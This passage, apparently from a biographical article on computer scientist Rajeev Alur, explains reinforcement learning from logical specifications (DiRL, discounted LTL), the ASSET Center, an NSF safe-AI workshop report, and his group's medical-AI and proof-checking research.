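SPECTRL learns all parts of a task together, which becomes slow when the task is long and offers choices. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal, Bastani and Alur, 2021) introduced DiRL, which instead converts the specification into a graph. Each node is a region that the robot may have to reach, and each edge is a subtask with its own policy. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, then chooses the path. The length of an edge is −log P, where P is the probability that its policy succeeds. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path has the highest overall chance of success.

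In a simple example, a robot can reach its goal via A or via B. DiRL first trains a policy for each opening leg, and these succeed with probability 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. The length of a leg is the negative natural logarithm of its success probability, so the lengths are 0.11 and 0.36. Because A is nearer, DiRL next trains the leg from A to the goal, which succeeds with probability 0.6. The route via A then has a total length of 0.62 and a success probability of 0.54. Since B is only 0.36 from the start, a route via B could still be shorter, so DiRL also trains the leg from B to the goal, which succeeds with probability 0.9. The route via B has a length of 0.46 and a success probability of 0.63, so DiRL chooses it even though the opening leg to A was more likely to succeed.

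If the first leg to B had succeeded only half the time, its length would have been 0.69, more than the whole route via A. DiRL would have stopped without training the second leg. That would have been the right choice, because even a perfect second leg could not have raised that route's chance of success above 0.5. Training in this order also lets the policy for the leg from A practise from the places in A where the previous policy leaves the robot.

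The product of the probabilities is a lower bound on the chance that the robot satisfies the specification, though DiRL estimates each probability from sample runs. Dijkstra's algorithm is guaranteed to find the best path only if the lengths are fixed. Here they depend on where earlier policies leave the robot, so the search is a heuristic. DiRL also chooses a single route, even if the best way onward depends on where in a region the robot ends up. It needs a simulator that can restart from any previously visited state.

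The main benchmark was a simulated building with 16 rooms and five specifications of increasing length, each made up of repeated choices between two routes around an obstacle. The baselines were SPECTRL, TLTL, two algorithms based on reward machines (automata that issue rewards) and R-AVI, which also combines planning with learning. The baselines handled at most the first two specifications, while DiRL learned good policies for all five. The amount of training DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. Jothimurugan and colleagues also tested three tasks in which a simulated robot arm picks up a block and moves it to a target, and again only DiRL learned effective policies.

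### What no algorithm can guarantee

In the theoretical paper *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) examined what a learning algorithm can guarantee when the specification has no time limit, as in "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay safe". They used linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard logic for such requirements. They modeled the environment as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The learner doesn't know these probabilities and can only try actions and observe the results.

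A common approach is to translate the specification into a discounted reward, in which a reward n steps away counts only γⁿ times its value for some γ below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and reaching the goal is worth 1. A risky policy that reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9, and otherwise never, scores 0.89. A slow policy that always reaches it after 100 steps scores 0.37. The learner therefore chooses the risky policy, although the slow one is more likely to meet the specification. A γ closer to 1 would fix this case, but the problem would return if the slow route were long enough. Alur and colleagues proved that in some environments no discounted reward, even one that depends on the entire history, is right for all possible probabilities.

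A more basic obstacle affects every learning algorithm, whatever reward it uses. Suppose a robot must stay in a safe state forever and can choose between two actions. One is perfectly safe, and the other causes irreversible failure one time in a million. Repeating the risky action forever is certain to end in failure. But after a thousand tries of each action, there is a 99.9% chance that the robot has seen no failure and has no basis for choosing between them. More tries would help, but a smaller risk, such as one in a billion, would require many more.

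The usual standard for a guarantee is that the algorithm be probably approximately correct (PAC). With high probability, the number of times it outputs a policy that is not close to optimal must stay within a limit. This limit may depend on the size of the environment, the specification and the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the unknown probabilities. Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications, and the proof can be adapted to "eventually reach the goal". At the same time, Yang, Littman and Carbin showed that an LTL specification has a PAC algorithm if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

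A deadline therefore removes the obstacle. Knowing more about the environment, such as the smallest probability that any possible transition can have, can also help. Alur and colleagues pointed out that existing algorithms for LTL often work well in practice, perhaps because realistic environments have structure that the theory leaves out.

### Discounting the logic

Two years later, in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023), Alur, Bastani and colleagues responded by changing the logic. They adapted a version of LTL by Almagor, Boker and Kupferman that gives each run a score between 0 and 1 instead of pass or fail. A run that reaches the goal after n steps scores λⁿ, where λ is a discount factor below 1, and a run that stays safe for n steps before failing scores 1 − λⁿ. If λ is 0.99, the action that fails one time in a million averages about 0.9999 and the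 safe action scores 1. Both actions are close to optimal, so the learner no longer has to tell them apart.

Alur and colleagues proved that a PAC algorithm exists for this logic. Later events count for less and less, so the algorithm can ignore everything after a certain point, about 460 steps away with a λ of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01. But it records every possible history up to that point, and the number of histories can grow exponentially. The proof therefore shows that learning with a guarantee is possible, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

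A specification can use different discount factors for different requirements, but then the best policy may need unlimited memory. If all the factors are the same, the specification translates exactly into a reward machine and finite memory is enough. The results stood as follows in 2023:

| Specification | Memory for the best policy | Computing the best policy when probabilities are known | PAC learning when they are unknown |
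|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounting | Finite | Possible | Possible |
| LTL | Finite | Possible | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL | Can be infinite | Not known | Possible |
| Discounted LTL with a single factor | Finite | Possible | Possible |

Discounting restores the guarantee by weakening the requirement. With a λ of 0.99, a controller that is certain to crash at step 1,000 scores 0.99996, so a learner can meet its target with a system that always fails eventually. A larger λ can push the failure further into the future, but the learner then has to account for more future steps.

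### Later work

Alur's group continued to work on both verification and training. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022) cites two of the group's results: Verisig 2.0, and a paper on learning and verifying neural network controllers in parts, which Ivanov and Jothimurugan wrote with Alur, Bastani and two master's students. In January 2025, Alur lectured in Tokyo on neurosymbolic learning.

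Other researchers have built on SPECTRL. CLAPS (2023) trains neural networks with a formal guarantee that they satisfy a SPECTRL specification. SPECTRL and DiRL do not provide this guarantee. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) deals with specifications that are correct but too coarse to guide learning. Its tool, AutoSpec, automatically adds detail so that any run satisfying the new version also satisfies the original. It made learning possible for specifications that existing methods could not handle.

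Recent proofs about trained controllers cover much more than the racing car's seven seconds. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car with a neural network controller avoids collisions on a highway however long the trip lasts, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. Their model has a single lane, with other cars only ahead or behind. They also found that the simulator supplied for the case study did not match its written specification, and they still found many counterexamples after trying to correct the mismatch.

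## The ASSET Center, medical AI and his public statements

### The ASSET Center

Penn Engineering founded the ASSET Center in the summer of 2022, with Alur as its first director. Its stated aims are that designers should be able to guarantee that an AI system does what they designed it to do, and that users should be able to trust it to do what they expect. Meeting the first aim doesn't ensure the second, because a system can work exactly as designed and still surprise the person using it.

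The ASSET Center connects researchers in machine learning, programming languages, robotics and other fields, and it chose medicine as its first area of application. *About ASSET* lists the center's first workshops with Penn's medical school. One was about whether caregivers would ever trust an AI system's recommendations, and another was about biased AI and health disparities. The center gives seed grants to projects that grow out of such meetings. According to the center, six medical projects received grants in 2024.

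By November 2023 the center had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students, Melissa Pappas (2023) reported in *Penn Engineering's ASSET Center*. Its first annual symposium that October drew over 100 researchers and clinicians to discuss AI in health care. One member, Osbert Bastani, was developing a component that attaches a calibrated probability to a chatbot's answer, so that answers marked 80% would be right about 80% of the time. He was also training models on data from patients of African ancestry, an underserved group with higher rates of glaucoma.

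In January 2025 the center was holding events in Amy Gutmann Hall, Penn's new data science building. That September it co-hosted a research fair with 13 faculty talks and more than 30 posters, according to the newsletter *Weekly Media Update* (2025).

Companies give the center money and mentors. The Penn Center for Innovation's *New ASSET Center* describes plans for a corporate affiliates programme, and by late 2023 the center was offering students mentors from industry. Amazon Web Services (AWS) gave $700,000 for ten doctoral students in 2024, according to the Computational Social Listening Lab's *Penn Engineering PhD Students Receive Amazon Funding to Advance Trustworthy AI* (2024). It gave $840,000 for twelve students for 2026, again $70,000 each. The 2026 fellows study topics such as uncertainty in language models and AI agents that write code or prove theorems. The ASSET Center's announcement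 of these fellowships and Alur's Penn Engineering profile both call him the center's founding director, and neither mentions a successor.

These figures measure the center's activity, not whether it has made AI systems more trustworthy. That depends on its members' research, including Alur's recent papers on medicine and language models.

### Public statements on trust

When Penn announced the center in 2022, Alur said that a system's trustworthiness "depends on the person who needs to trust it". A patient whose device delivers medication automatically might care more about safety, he said, while a clinician might care more about explanations, because clinicians need to understand the reasons for a diagnosis. One system may therefore need several specifications, since a drug pump could keep every dose within safe limits without being able to explain how it chose them.

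In November 2023 he told Melissa Pappas, "We didn't expect this AI boom". He said researchers were working as quickly as they could to keep the new tools safe but did not have all the solutions yet.

In February 2024, Penn Engineering joined the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that includes IBM and Intel. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian, Alur said that media stories about the dangers of AI made it critical to bridge "the trust gap between developers of AI technology and skeptical users". Users are right to be sceptical if a system is unreliable, even though better publicity could also narrow the gap. In 2022, Alur had emphasised making AI-based decisions more reliable and transparent.

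When he received the 2024 Knuth Prize, he told Penn CIS that AI was becoming a key component of computer systems and that ensuring society can trust these systems would motivate his future research. In 2026 he named multimodal AI, which combines data such as text and images, and agentic AI, which plans and acts with some independence, as two newer challenges. In a more optimistic message to the Federated Logic Conference that July, he described AI and formal methods as helping each other. None of these statements addresses catastrophic risk, the regulation of AI or the alignment of frontier models.

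### The workshop on the science of safe AI

Alur's most detailed account of what research should do next is *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025. It presents the conclusions of a workshop that the ASSET Center hosted on 26 February 2025 for researchers funded by the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which the NSF runs in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Most of these researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods, so Alur also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language processing. His co-authors, Corina Păsăreanu, Greg Durrett, Hadas Kress-Gazit and René Vidal, led the discussions.

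They say that designers of learning algorithms have traditionally aimed for accuracy and that current models lack adequate safety guarantees. They want safety to be a design objective from the start. The AI industry gives safety lower priority, they argue, because companies find it hard to make money from it, and government-funded academics should take it on. They are themselves academics who depend on such funding, and they offer no data on what companies spend.

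The workshop's participants did not agree on a single definition of safety, but the definitions they discussed fall into three groups:

- Safety of the system's state, for example that a quadrotor never hits the ceiling.
- Safety against adversaries who manipulate the system's inputs or training data.
- Safety for the people who use the system, which includes being able to explain its behaviour and limits. By this standard, a model that makes a correct prediction for the wrong reasons is unsafe.

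They did agree that context matters. A robot spilling water is a nuisance in a laboratory but can be dangerous in the home of someone who needs assistance.

Alur and colleagues therefore call for specification languages that can combine absolute rules with statistical ones, and for shared benchmarks covering many kinds of safety problem. They recommend neurosymbolic methods, as well as formal verification inside the workflow of AI agents. For medicine, they want statistical tools that let developers retrain a model as new patient data arrive without lowering the standard of evaluation. They expect progress to require collaboration among researchers in human-AI interaction, learning theory, foundation models and formal methods.

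### Safety without a complete specification

An obvious objection to applying formal methods here is that a proof requires a specification and a model of the environment. Engineers can write both for a railway gate, but nobody has a formal specification of a correct diagnosis or a helpful answer, or a complete model of a patient or a conversation.

Alur and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that formal verification scales poorly and often cannot handle requirements about meaning, and that any new patient may differ from those in the training data.

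They propose, in part, accepting weaker guarantees. Under a probabilistic guarantee, for instance, a requirement holds with a certain probability. This suits complex systems better than a worst-case proof, but it can miss rare events and may fail if the system meets different inputs from those the researchers assumed. Another option is to monitor the system while it runs. A monitor could keep a drug pump within a dose limit without any model of the patient, but it couldn't check the diagnosis behind the prescription, because the correct diagnosis is usually unknown at that point.

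They suggest filling in the missing specifications by using language models to help people work out their requirements, or by using text to state requirements about images. These are ideas for research, so the objection still holds for most of what a doctor or a chatbot does. Worst-case guarantees are also not always desirable, and participants worried that overestimating the worst case could make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe.

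For now, researchers can at least state and check partial requirements. A doctor can't define the correct sepsis prediction in every case, but can reasonably demand that a patient's risk score not fluctuate when nothing has changed. Alur's group has begun to measure such properties.

### The ARPA-H project

Alur leads a four-year, $7 million project for the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency that funds biomedical research. Penn announced the project soon after he won the Knuth Prize. The project is meant to help clinicians build AI systems that predict how patients will respond to treatment for breast cancer, heart attacks and sepsis, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn researchers receive grant to develop AI systems supporting personalized medical treatments*.

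The engineers on the project include Mayur Naik and Eric Wong. They work with specialists in cardiology, cancer, intensive care and biomedical statistics at Penn, and with Ravi Parikh of Emory University. The clinicians supply the practical constraints, such as which health data are available, what thresholds apply to medical markers and whether an AI system would fit into existing routines. Vijay Kumar, the dean of Penn Engineering, said that Alur's formal languages and verification tools would be crucial.

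Two papers show what members of the team have done so far. *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data* (Keoliya, Choi and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Alur, Naik and Wong, acknowledges an ARPA-H award for "Safe and Explainable AI", which is probably this project. In the other, the same three engineers worked with two of the project's cardiologists, Rajat Deo and Sameed Khatana, on a model for heart recordings. Both papers are about predicting medical events, not yet how a patient will respond to treatment, and neither covers breast cancer.

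### Stable warnings

Keoliya and colleagues studied systems that continually estimate a patient's risk of an emergency. Such warnings matter most for conditions like sepsis, where each hour of delayed treatment is associated with a 4% to 9% increase in mortality. But if the estimate swings up and down without new evidence, clinicians may stop trusting it or tire of the alarms.

The researchers therefore built CAREBench, a set of six prediction tasks that tests stability as well as accuracy. It uses hospital data from three public collections, including laboratory results, heart recordings and radiology reports. To measure instability, they take pairs of moments at most ten minutes apart, divide the change in the risk score by the time between them and average the results, so a score that never changes gets a zero. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 in six minutes, for example, is a rate of 3 per hour.

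They compared two decision-tree methods, three small neural models and Qwen3-32B, a large language model that received instructions but no training on the tasks. The table gives accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who will have the event above one who will not, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Event | Hours ahead | Best AUROC | Qwen3 AUROC | Qwen3 instability | Highest instability of other models |
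|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerously high potassium | 1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 10.67 | 0.02 |
| Dangerously low blood sugar | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 11.68 | 0.03 |
| Deterioration of vital signs | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Sepsis | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 1.37 | 0.06 |
| Death in hospital | 12 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Qwen3 was the best at predicting death in hospital, a task where it could also use radiology reports, but it was the least stable model on every task. The gap in stability was very large for the two blood tests and much smaller for sepsis and deteriorating vital signs. No model predicted sepsis well, and the best F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was about 0.12 out of 1. A model that caught half the cases would get this score if 93% of its alarms were false.

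The most stable model on several tasks was a version of GPT-2 that first predicts the patient's future measurements and then the risk. For high potassium, its score crossed the alarm threshold an average of 0.31 times per patient, compared with 1.71 for ordinary GPT-2. Stability alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that always gave every patient the same score would be perfectly stable. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also penalises a score that moves because the patient's condition has changed. The measure is a partial specification, and they test models against it on past records instead of proving that the models meet it.

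### Forecasting heart rhythms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Earlier language models for ECGs could classify a recording, usually ten seconds long, but not forecast what would happen next. *CAMEL* (Velingker, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that can process much longer recordings and forecast an abnormal rhythm while the heartbeat is still normal.

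CAMEL cuts the signal from each electrode channel into one-second pieces. A small neural network compresses each piece into 64 numbers, and another layer converts these into the same form as the words processed by Google's language model MedGemma-4B. This lets the model process a mixture of ECG and text. Pieces recorded at the same moment on different channels can influence one another because they show the same heartbeat.

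Training had five stages. The network first learned to reconstruct over a billion one-second pieces of ECG recordings from 13 public datasets. The full model then learned to answer simple questions, calculate quantities such as heart rate, converse about one or two ECGs and finally write forecasts. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, generated the example conversations and forecasts. For the forecasts, it used medical criteria that cardiologists had checked.

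The researchers tested how well CAMEL and other models forecast atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter, two rhythm disorders, one to ten minutes ahead. CAMEL scored 12.4% higher than models trained specifically for the task and 21.1% higher than other ECG language models. The first comparison is more informative because CAMEL's training included forecasting on data from the same collection, while the other language models' training did not. Forecasts were less accurate further ahead and more accurate with longer recordings.

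CAMEL also generates explanations for its forecasts. In one example, it predicts atrial fibrillation three minutes ahead, and the explanation refers to the variation between heartbeats and the number of early beats. A clinician can check these measurements against the recording. But even if the measurements and the forecast are both correct, the forecast may have been based on something else.

### Language models as proof checkers

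Mathematics, unlike medicine, has an exact standard of correctness, but a proof in ordinary language can omit steps or state them ambiguously. In early 2026, software that translates such proofs into a form a computer can check with certainty still handled these gaps and ambiguities poorly, so many researchers used language models to judge proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026), which Alur co-authored, examined how capable such a model has to be.

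They gave six models AI-written solutions to Olympiad-level problems that human experts had already graded. Two were leading commercial models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open models. The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct proofs a model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. It ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5 model to 87.7% for Gemini. The researchers also asked each model to judge every proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The small models were up to 25% worse on this measure.

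The small models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty argument, or supplied a missing step themselves and then approved the proof. One prompt made use of their tendency to fill gaps by asking the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. Prompt wording also affected the strongest models. A strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3% because it led the model to reject many correct proofs.

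Naik and colleagues then used eight prompts to judge each proof twelve times, and accepted it if at least eight judgments were favourable. This raised the small models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and their consistency by up to 15.9%, enough for the smaller Qwen3.5 model to perform about as well as Gemini. In Alur's work on program synthesis, a solver proved the final program correct, so the learner proposing programs could be unreliable. Here the combined judge still makes mistakes, so agreement among its judgments is evidence that a proof is right but does not guarantee it.
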